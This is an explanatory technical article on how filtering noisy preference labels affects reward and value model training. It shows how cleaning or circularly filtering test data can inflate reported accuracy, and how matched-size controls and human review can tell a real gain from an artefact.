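# Filtering responses in reward and value model training: effects on reported scores and on answer quality

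## Reward models, value models and the numbers reported for them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a complete answer to a prompt with a single number, which should be higher for better answers. A value model, also called a critic, takes a prompt and a partly written answer and predicts the reward that the finished answer will get. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use both models to train it towards answers that people like or that are correct. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks the next action, which here is the next token (a word or part of one).

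Reward models and value models learn from labels, some of which are wrong. Teams therefore often filter their data before training, and the scores they report afterwards usually go up. The meaning of that increase depends on where each score comes from.

### One prompt through the pipeline

The policy draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Given the prompt "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old.", it might answer once that air scatters blue light more than red, and another time that the sky gets its colour from the sea. An annotator reads both answers and records which is better. The prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer together form a preference pair.

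The annotator may be a person or another language model. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), there is interest in AI annotators because human labels are expensive and because people can no longer judge the output well on some tasks.

A developer trains the reward model on many thousands of such pairs. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. Zhong and colleagues also describe generative reward models, which output a judgment as text, and outcome reward models, which are trained on right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions and output the probability that a solution is correct.

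The developer can now improve the answers in two ways. Best-of-N samples N answers from the unchanged policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers about the sky score 0.4, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9, the user sees the one that scored 1.2. Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The reward model scores the policy's answers, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the final result (a verifier) often replaces the reward model.

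### What the reward model learns

Most reward models that learn from pairs use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning. Write r(x, y⁺) for the score of the winning answer to prompt x and r(x, y⁻) for the score of the losing one. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

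Suppose the answer about scattered light scores 1.2, the answer about the sea scores 0.4, and the annotator picked the first. The difference is 0.8, the sigmoid σ turns it into a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had picked the answer about the sea, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

Training corrects the score difference with a strength of one minus that probability. The right label here pushes the scores apart with strength 0.31, and the wrong label pushes them the other way with strength 0.69. The imbalance grows with the model's confidence. At a score difference of 4, a wrong label pushes about 55 times as hard as a right one. This is the simplest argument for removing wrong labels before training. However, a right label on a pair the reward model has misjudged produces the same strong push, so a large loss alone doesn't show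 whether the label or the model is wrong.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every pairwise comparison and every best-of-N choice for that prompt unchanged, but moves the whole prompt up or down relative to other prompts. If the answers to one prompt score 5.1 and 4.8 and the answers to another score 1.2 and 0.4, a filter that keeps everything above 2 would keep both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second, although the loss includes no comparison between the two prompts.

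### What the value model learns

The value model's target is the expected final reward given the text so far:

$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, y_{<t}\big],$$

where y₍<t₎ is the answer up to token t, R is the reward for the finished answer, and the expectation runs over all the ways in which the policy might continue. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is simply the probability of success. A policy might solve some algebra problem 60% of the time. An ideal value model would then output 0.6 at the start of the answer, perhaps 0.8 after a sound first step, and 0.1 after a slip with a minus sign.

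Training a value model does not require anyone to label partial answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the usual settings for this kind of training, the target at every point in an answer is the reward that the finished answer received. A correct solution of 2,000 tokens therefore yields 2,000 training examples, all with the target 1, including those from before the policy had written anything useful. Each target is crude, but over many answers the prediction settles near the average outcome. That average depends on the policy, so the right value for a given partial answer changes as the policy improves.

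Process reward models also evaluate unfinished solutions, but they score each step. Some are trained on people's judgements of whether a step is correct. Others use a cheaper method, described by Zhong and colleagues, in which a language model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the step is labelled by how often the model reaches the right answer. A process reward model trained on such labels learns something very close to a value.

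Three training methods come up throughout the literature:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a value model next to the policy. It makes tokens more probable when the final reward exceeds the value model's prediction and less probable when it falls short, and it limits the size of each update.
- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value model. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two correct answers out of eight, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
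- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of winners relative to losers, measured against a frozen copy of the starting policy.

Researchers disagree about whether a value model is worth training. Li and colleagues note that recent reasoning systems are trained without one, because it takes a lot of memory and its estimates looked unreliable, while a smaller body of work tries to fix these problems. Whether it helps seems to depend on the task. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models with PPO, which uses a value model, and with GRPO, which does not. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, PPO reached a success rate of 31% and GRPO 16%. On competition mathematics they were almost level, at 37.3% and 37.9%.

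### Numbers about the scoring model

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the labelled winner higher. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure does not depend on how far apart the scores are, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

The reward margin is the winner's score minus the loser's, averaged over all pairs. If three pairs have differences of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.3, the accuracy is two in three and the margin is 0.2. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 2 without changing how the reward model ranks any pair. A margin therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale of the scores.

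Both numbers also appear in the logs of DPO runs, where they are easy to misread. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of training methods, defines the "reward" of an answer there as its log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model, with the difference multiplied by a constant. The logged accuracy is the share of pairs in which the winner has the higher reward. It therefore measures how the policy rates answers already in the dataset, which the policy need not have written, and it can rise without anyone checking the answers the policy does write.

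For value models the usual figure is explained variance, the share of the variation in final rewards that the predictions account for. Pan and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},$$

with G the final reward and V̂ the prediction. Take four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 and predictions 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The rewards have variance 0.25, the errors have variance 0.20, and the explained variance is 0.2. A value model that always outputs the same number gets 0. Below 0, its predictions are worse than a constant and add noise to PPO's updates. This does happen: in the run that Li and colleagues describe, explained variance started at −32 and climbed to about 0.55. Nor is 1 generally within reach. If the policy solves every problem in a set exactly half the time, the best possible prediction before the first token is 0.5 throughout,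 and even a perfect value model has an explained variance of 0 at that point.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example of four answers, three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Researchers can compute AUC over all problems at once or separately within each problem. The pooled AUC also rises when a model scores answers to easy problems higher than answers to hard ones.

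Adding a constant to every prediction changes neither explained variance nor AUC, so neither can detect a value model that is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere. Li and colleagues compared nine checkpoints of one value model and found that good ranking did not ensure good calibration. All nine ranked answers well, but the cut-off that best separated correct answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

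### Numbers about the answers

The remaining numbers are computed from answers that the policy wrote or a selection procedure kept. Some of these numbers still rely on the reward model to evaluate the answers.

Average reward is the mean score that the reward model gives to the policy's answers over a set of prompts. Most plots of reinforcement learning runs show it. It is a fair way to compare two policies only when the reward model and the prompts are the same for both. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine the level of each prompt's scores. An average of 4.1 from a reward model trained on filtered data therefore can't be compared with an average of 2.3 from one trained on the full data.

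"Best-of-N score" can mean two things. The first is the reward model's own score for the answer it kept, which was 1.2 in the example above, against an average of 0.55 for the four samples. On average, this score can't fall as N grows, because the highest score among more samples is at least as high. The second is the quality of the kept answer by some other measure, such as the share of kept solutions that a verifier accepts. Only the second can show whether the reward model picks well.

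Win rate compares two sources of answers directly. For best-of-N, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines it as the probability that the selected answer is preferred to one drawn from a reference policy, averaged over prompts. The same language model sampled once is a convenient reference. Two identical policies have a win rate of 50% against each other.

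The definition doesn't specify whose preference counts, and the result depends heavily on this. If the reward model that chose the answer also judges the comparison, the best of four samples beats a fifth with probability 4/5 for any reward model, as long as there are no ties. Even a reward model that assigned random scores would get 80%. If people or an independent LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare answers) decided instead, the random reward model would get 50%.

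### Noise, filters and mixed prompts

Label noise means labels that differ from those a careful assessment would give. For example, if a hurried annotator prefers the answer about the sea because it is longer and friendlier, the label is noisy. Noise matters in test data as well as training data. If one test label in ten is wrong, a reward model that always agreed with a careful assessment would have a pairwise accuracy of 90%.

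Response filtering means removing, before training, answers, pairs or step labels that seem noisy or uninformative. For example, a team might ask an LLM judge to compare the two answers about the sky again and drop the pair if the judge disagrees with the annotator. Filtering relies on a guess about which labels are bad, so it will remove some good labels and keep some bad ones.

A mixed prompt set pools prompts from several tasks, domains or sources, such as 10,000 arithmetic problems, 10,000 requests for advice and 10,000 programming tasks. Filtering rarely removes the same share from each. Suppose a filter keeps only the items on which annotators and the judge agree. If they agree on nearly all the arithmetic but only two thirds of the advice, arithmetic makes up a larger share of the filtered set than of the original.

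Suppose a team filters such a set, trains a new reward model on what is left, and sees pairwise accuracy rise from 71% to 78%. The new model may be better at telling good answers from bad ones, or the test pairs may have become easier. The higher accuracy doesn't show which, and in either case the team has not yet looked at any answers from the policy.

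## How filtering can raise a score without improving the model

The team whose reward model went from 71% to 78% could have got the whole increase without any change in how the model ranks answers. Most ways this can happen require filtering the test pairs as well as the training pairs. A team can easily do this by accident if it cleans its pooled dataset before splitting off a test set.

### Wrong labels in the test set

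Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer in a share a of pairs, and a share n of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right. It also gets credit when both are wrong, because there are only two answers to choose from. Its observed accuracy is therefore

$$a(1-n) + (1-a)n.$$

Consider a reward model that picks the better of two responses 80% of the time, tested on pairs where 25% of the labels are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, it agrees with a correct label on 60% of pairs (0.80 × 0.75) and with a wrong label on 5% (0.20 × 0.25), so it scores 65%. If a filter cuts the share of wrong labels to 5% and the model is still right 80% of the time, it scores 77% (0.76 + 0.01).

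If 25% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model would score only 75%. A model can score higher only by reproducing some of the labelling errors. Some overlap in errors is likely, since training and test labels usually come from the same annotators. In the extreme case, where a model with a true accuracy of 80% makes all its errors on mislabelled pairs, its observed accuracy is 95%, and correcting every wrong test label would lower it to 80%.

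Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, measured the effect on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between answers. They used a language model's likelihoods to flag 450 of the 8,552 test pairs as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of the labels as errors. They also repaired the training set in a similar way and trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on both versions. Their pairwise accuracies were:

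| Training data | Original test set | Test set without the 191 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 69.19% |
| Repaired | 68.96% | 69.76% |

A team that cleaned both the training and test data, then compared the original model on the original test set with the retrained model on the cleaned test set, would report a gain of 1.31 points. More than half of that gain comes from deleting about 2% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the original model matched the label on only about 36% of the deleted pairs, so deleting them raised its average. The rest of the gain comes from cleaning the training data, although it was measured with one full training run per version.

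### Fewer close pairs

Filtering can also raise a score without improving the model even when every label is right. If half the pairs in a test set are clear and half are close, a reward model that gets 95% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones right has an accuracy of 77.5%. Removing four fifths of the close pairs raises the same model's accuracy to about 89%.

Real differences in difficulty are at least this large. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has easy, normal and hard versions that differ in the style of the two answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that one of their earlier reward models scored 88.9% on the easy pairs, 71.9% on the normal ones and 42.1% on the hard ones. The average is 67.6%, but without the hard pairs it would be 80.4%.

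Filters tend to remove close pairs because annotators split on them, LLM judges contradict their labels, and the reward model's loss on them is high, all of which look like signs of a labelling error. Close pairs are also mislabelled more often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the choices of 114 models on about 21,000 benchmark items and flagged an item when the choices fitted better on the assumption that stronger models match its label less often. They flagged 15% of RM-Bench's easy chat pairs and 32% of the hard ones. In many doubtful RM-Bench pairs, the labelled winner is a deliberately short answer and the loser is a detailed one with a small error inserted, and a reasonable reader might still prefer the loser. A filter aimed at wrong labels will therefore usually make the test easier too, and the new accuracy doesn't show how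 much of the rise comes from removing wrong labels and how much from removing hard pairs.

A reward model's score also depends on the test's format. In most categories of RewardBench 2, the model must pick the one right answer from four, so guessing gets 25%. A model that scored the right answer above each wrong one 80% of the time, independently, would pick the right answer only 51% of the time. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs of answers.

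### Circular filtering

Filtering is circular when a team uses the reward model it will score, or a closely related one, to select the test pairs. If the team drops every pair that the reward model ranks differently from the label, the model scores 100%.

Filtering the test set can raise a reward model's accuracy without changing the model, and milder cases are harder to notice. Suppose a reward model is trained on an LLM judge's labels and matches the judge on 90% of test pairs, whether or not the judge agrees with the annotators. If the judge disagrees with the annotators on 20% of the pairs, the model's accuracy against the annotators' labels is 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Dropping those pairs raises it to 90%. The increase is the same whether the judge or the annotators were right about the dropped pairs.

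*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that suggest the size of this effect. An open reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other data contradicted 26% of the human labels in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo, assessing the same answers, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked in line with the label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs it had ranked against the label both times. If these rates held for all pairs, keeping only those on which GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans would raise the reward model's accuracy from 74% to about 88%. The filter might mainly remove human mistakes, or the two models might share preferences that people don't. Agreement between the models can't show which.

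Benchmark labels can introduce the same problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 chose the winning responses for some of RewardBench's difficult chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

Circular filters are also common in training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found that adding a set of adversarial safety pairs hurt general performance more than it improved safety, so they kept only the pairs that the previous version of their reward model already ranked correctly. This can be a sensible choice for training, but the previous version would score 100% on test pairs chosen this way, so a fair test needs pairs that were not selected by the filter.

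### Overlap with a benchmark, and tuning to it

Outside data only helps if the training set doesn't contain it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines contamination as the use of evaluation data in training, intentional or not. It gives the example of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose prompts overlap with the benchmark TruthfulQA. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a language model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks with one fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. The contaminated model scored 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks.

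The evidence is less clear for reward models. After the RewardBench maintainers warned of an overlap in the 2024 Skywork data, Liu and colleagues found 5,402 training prompts that matched benchmark prompts. They removed most of them and retrained their two models, whose scores rose by 0.6 and 0.5 points. They guess that many of the removed pairs, despite sharing prompts with the benchmark, had preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's.

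A team can also fit a benchmark without training on its data, by choosing the filter that gives the highest score. If ten filters are equally good and each measured score carries an independent random error of one point, the highest-scoring filter will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Further filtering raised the 2024 project's larger model from 93.8% to 96.3% on RewardBench, but the team did not release that version, partly because it was unclear whether the score reflected overfitting. That doubt was reasonable. In the 2025 follow-up, Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably carry over to seven newer benchmarks.

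On preference items that Land and Bikel had flagged as mislabelled, one of the new Skywork models matched the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. This could be because its 26 million training pairs included benchmark items or because it was tuned to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data is not public. They treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

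### Less data, and a different mix

Even a filter that never touches the test set can change the size, label quality and task mix of the training data at once. The 2024 Skywork project cut 378,000 pairs to about 80,000, and the RewardBench score of its larger model rose from 92.6% to 93.8%. The team had selected more generously from mathematics and code than from other tasks, and mathematics ended up as half of the largest source. The improvement might come from cleaner labels or from a task mix closer to what RewardBench tests. The reported comparison doesn't include a random subset of 80,000 pairs, which would at least have shown the effect of size.

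A matched-size control is a random subset of the unfiltered data with as many examples as the filtered set. Without it, a comparison with the full set can understate or overstate the benefit of better labels. Losing data usually lowers the score, so a filtered set that only matches the score of the full set may have much better labels. But training on a smaller set for the same number of passes means fewer updates, which can itself keep a model from memorising noise. If the filter has changed the proportions of different prompts, the control should have the new proportions too.

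Training on several random subsets also shows how much of a score difference is due to chance. In the 2025 Skywork project, the scores of reward models trained on three comparable subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. Plain filtering by LLMs raised the starting model's score by 0.1 points, well within that range, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3.

### When filtering does improve the model

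Filtering can also improve the model itself. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that corrupt the training labels on purpose and leave the test labels alone. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a reward model trained on everything explained 64% of the variance in the untouched test labels. A model trained with a method that leaves out answers whose labels conflict with those of similar answers explained 77%. On HelpSteer, a helpfulness dataset, the same method raised the share from 9% to 31%. The test set was the same for both models, so an easier or cleaner test set can't explain the gain.

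Noise of this kind affects pairwise accuracy much less. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models kept most of their accuracy with 30% of training labels flipped, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Both results follow from the formula for test noise. If careful annotators would prefer an answer with probability p, and random errors flip a share n of the labels, the label favours that answer with probability p(1 − n) + (1 − p)n. As long as n is below one half, this is above 50% whenever p is, so the correct ranking stays the same and only the confidence shrinks. At 30% noise the probability can't exceed 70%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85.

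Real labelling errors are rarely purely random. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the labels are biased in the same direction on thousands of pairs, and more data of the same kind won't correct the bias. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, a measure of how well the label is supported, made a reward model worse on the test set. Flipping those labels improved the model, which suggests that most of them were wrong.

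A noisy test set can hide a real improvement. Observed accuracy equals n + a(1 − 2n), where a is true accuracy and n is the noise rate, so each point of real improvement adds only 1 − 2n points to the score. If filtering raises a reward model's true accuracy from 80% to 84%, a test set with 25% noise shows a rise from 65% to 67%. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the team could easily conclude that filtering had no effect. With 5% noise, the score rises from 77% to 80.6%. Cleaning the test set is therefore worth doing, provided that the models trained with and without filtering are both scored on the cleaned set.

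### How noisy preference data is

Current estimates depend at least as much on the method as on the data:

| Data | Estimated noise | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training set | 14.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro examined random pairs next to a contradicting neighbour (Song and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF, test set | 18.4% | Same method |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | Cleanlab, a label-checking program (Pan and colleagues) |
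| SHP | 47.8% | Same method |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | Same method |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% | Same method |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | Same method |
| Seven benchmarks | 5% overall, up to 32% in one subset | Pattern of choices by 114 models (Land and Bikel) |

Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. Its two highest figures probably overstate how many labels are wrong. The analysis lists 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the program apparently received each answer separately, marked as a winner or a loser. The winner for one prompt can easily be a worse answer than the loser for another, so a classifier given single answers will contradict many labels that are correct as comparisons.

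The lower figures for HH-RLHF are based on one language model's verdicts. When Song and colleagues had models from three companies examine the flagged test pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them, mainly because some required stronger evidence than others before calling a label wrong. None of the estimates in the table comes from people carefully reassessing a random sample, which would be the obvious way to measure label noise as defined here.

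### Noise and disagreement

Some of what these methods flag is disagreement between annotators rather than error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, such as variation caused by a slip of attention or an unclear guideline. It treats disagreement as information worth keeping when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

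In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators had more than slight preferences for different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

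Removing pairs that people disagree on raises the highest score any model can reach. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the best possible reward model matches a randomly chosen person's label 60% of the time. If half of a test set is pairs like this and the other half is unanimous, the highest possible score is 80%. Dropping the split pairs raises it to 100% without correcting any of the model's mistakes. This filtering often happens before a dataset reaches its users. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement.

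Dropping split pairs, on which annotators disagree, from a test can be justified because a single "correct" answer makes little sense for them. Dropping them from training does more harm. Standard reward models already score split pairs almost as decisively as unanimous ones, and a model trained without split pairs cannot learn the difference.

### Telling a gain from an artefact

The team whose new reward model scored 78% on the filtered test pairs can most easily check whether the model improved by running the old model on those pairs and the new model on the original pairs. If the old model also scores 78% on the filtered pairs, the increase came from the change in the test set. If the new model scores higher than the old one on both sets, the difference comes from the models.

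The team can also group the original test pairs by difficulty, using a measure independent of both reward models, such as annotator agreement. It can then compare the models within each group and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the original test set. This prevents a surplus of easy pairs from raising the overall score.

Finding out what the filter removes requires human review. Reviewers should judge a random sample of the kept pairs and another of the dropped pairs, without seeing the original labels or the models' scores. If they reverse 60% of the dropped labels and 5% of the kept ones, the filter is finding labeling errors. If they reverse 15% of the dropped labels and can't decide on most of the other dropped pairs, the filter is mainly removing pairs that are hard to judge.

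Evaluators need new prompts to address overlap between training data and benchmarks. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations with users and checked every prompt against twenty common evaluations. Including items known to be mislabelled can also help detect overlap, because a reward model that matches the wrong labels unusually often has probably learned something about the benchmark.

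A team can credit the gain to the filter only after comparing the result with retraining on several random subsets of the same size as the filtered set, with the same mix of prompts and number of updates. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of thirteen cleaning methods, separates identifying unreliable data from treating it, either by deleting it or by flipping its label. Trying both treatments on the same flagged pairs is also informative, because flipping leaves the amount of data unchanged.

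## Filtering response pairs with judges, annotators and reward models

The usual way to find bad labels is to check them against an LLM judge, a careful annotator or another reward model. When the check contradicts a label, what to do with that label depends on how accurate the check is.

Suppose the original labels are right 80% of the time and a judge is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The label and the judge then agree on 68% of the pairs, and keeping only those pairs cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 6%. On the other 32%, the label and the judge are each right half the time, so deleting these pairs removes as many correct labels as wrong ones, and flipping the labels to match the judge doesn't make them more accurate. A judge that is right 95% of the time disagrees with the label on only 23% of the pairs and is right on 83% of those, so flipping those labels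 does make them more accurate.

If the annotator and the judge share a bias, their errors are not independent, and the wrong labels they agree on will pass the filter.

### Ties and easy pairs

Some filters use the second opinion to choose which pairs to label. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline of this kind from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. For each prompt, an existing reward model first scored one answer from GPT-4 and one from the company's own model, and the team kept the prompt only if GPT-4's answer scored clearly higher. Several models, including some stronger than the model in training, then answered the remaining prompts.

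GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with different criteria for different kinds of prompt. The team dropped pairs with equal scores because they give the reward model nothing to learn. It also dropped pairs with extreme gaps, such as a 5 and a 1, because it assumed the reward model could already tell the two answers apart. These two filters removed nearly 60% of the pairs. Annotators reviewed the rest and threw out almost half, so about 20% of the original material reached the reward model.

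To test the pipeline, Hu and colleagues compared reward models trained on about 54,000 pairs from before the human review with models trained on the roughly 30,000 pairs that came out of it. Training on the reviewed pairs raised average accuracy on four public preference benchmarks from 67.5% to 68.3% for a model with 13 billion parameters, and from 70.4% to 71.4% for one with 65 billion. The larger model's accuracy rose most on OpenAI's summary comparisons (68.7% to 71.4%) and fell slightly on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers written with the help of web search (71.4% to 70.8%).

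The gain of about a point from little more than half the data is evidence that the human review helped. The experiment doesn't show whether the GPT-4 filter helped, because both reward models were trained on pairs that had already passed it.

Removing ties is nonetheless normal practice, since the label on a near-tie is not much better than random. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their training data, quotes the Llama 3 report, in which Meta describes using all its preference data for reward modelling after removing samples with similar responses.

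Researchers agree less about pairs with a wide gap. Hu and colleagues' reasoning fits the Bradley–Terry loss, under which a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly with 98% confidence pushes the scores apart with a strength of only 0.02. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead introduce two selection methods that look for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Their pipeline collects answers from 30 language models and picks two per prompt for an LLM judge to compare. They report matching or beating fixed selection rules with as little as one sixth of the labels, on tests that included school mathematics and instructions that a program can check.

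A wide gap makes the label more likely to be right, which Hu and colleagues leave out of their argument. Melikidze and colleagues also began with no labelled pairs, whereas Hu and colleagues recommend their pipeline for the later stages of improving a reward model, after the model has learned what it can from the easy pairs.

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, removed both doubtful and easy examples. R3 is a family of reward models that read a rubric (a written set of scoring criteria), write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. The team chose 20,000 varied examples from a pool of more than 4 million and had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, write the reasoning and a verdict for each. It then filtered twice:

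- It dropped every example on which DeepSeek-R1's verdict differed from the label, which left 13,772. This removes doubtful labels, and it also keeps R3 from imitating reasoning that ended in the wrong place.
- It had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer each remaining example five times, and dropped the example if all five answers were right. That left 3,949.

The first step removed a much larger share of some sources than of others. The published shares imply that it kept about 90% of the code comparisons but only about 40% of the examples from UltraFeedback, which consists mostly of general requests. It kept roughly a quarter of the single answers labelled 3 out of 5, perhaps because a middling score is hard to match exactly. After the last step, the main code and mathematics sources made up 47% of the data, up from 30% before filtering.

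Anugraha and colleagues trained no model on the unfiltered 20,000 examples, so they did not test the first filtering step. They tested the second by comparing the set of about 14,000 examples with the set of about 4,000. On RM-Bench, a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 84.0% with the larger set and 83.6% with the smaller one. With LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, it scored 83.5% with the larger set and 84.2% with the smaller one. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75.2% with the larger set to 73.0% with the smaller one. It seems that a strong base model doesn't need the easy examples, while a weaker one still learns something from them.

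One further run is a weak substitute for the missing size control. Qwen3-14B scored 81.5% before any of this training, 84.2% after training on 4,000 hard examples, and only 75.6% after training with LoRA on 7,000 of the 14,000 examples. Something in the 7,000-example run made the model worse, so the gap between the two trained scores is poor evidence for the filter.

### People with tools, and models trained on their labels

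The largest public project of this kind produced Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues pooled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models noted each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Annotators then labelled a small part of the data, which the team calls the gold labels. They used these notes, search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled more pairs, the silver labels, and the team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.

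The reward model's mistakes determined what to label next. For each gold pair, the team retrieved similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the gold winner. The number retrieved, k, was at most

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A pair that the reward model got wrong brought in up to eight similar pairs. A pair it got right brought in up to four if the model's confidence was 60%, and one if it was 95%. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 human labels in total.

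The second stage used no further human labels. It relied on the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified. One rule kept a pair if its original label matched the best reward model, and the language models relabelled the rest. A stricter rule kept a pair only if its label matched the gold reward model and either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this way without new labelling. This is circular filtering applied to training data, so the final models are likely to repeat the gold reward model's errors.

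To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on different versions of an early pool of 16 million pairs. These are the average benchmark scores at the start and after the eight rounds of the first stage:

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filter | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and the best reward model, without human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
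| The same, plus rejected pairs with flipped labels | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human labels | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with flipped labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The unfiltered data hardly helped, although every round added more of it. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs from the second stage didn't raise the reward model's score above its starting point. In a separate test, a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly less than one trained on the best single dataset (69.4). The filtered sets are smaller than the unfiltered one, so quantity can't explain the filter's advantage here.

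The benefit of human labels depended on the information and tools annotators had. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the starting model's score by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point spread between comparable subsets. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on each pair, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and language models as well. Without such tools, people reproduced 81% of the gold labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Language models that had seen similar gold examples reproduced 93% and 84%. Part of the models' lead may reflect a shared procedure, because the people who produced the gold labels used language models.

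The benchmark averages also call for caution. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they could not pick a winner. Liu and colleagues suspect that clear training data helps partly because benchmark pairs also have clear winners. If so, the filter makes the training data more like the tests, but not necessarily more like what users ask for.

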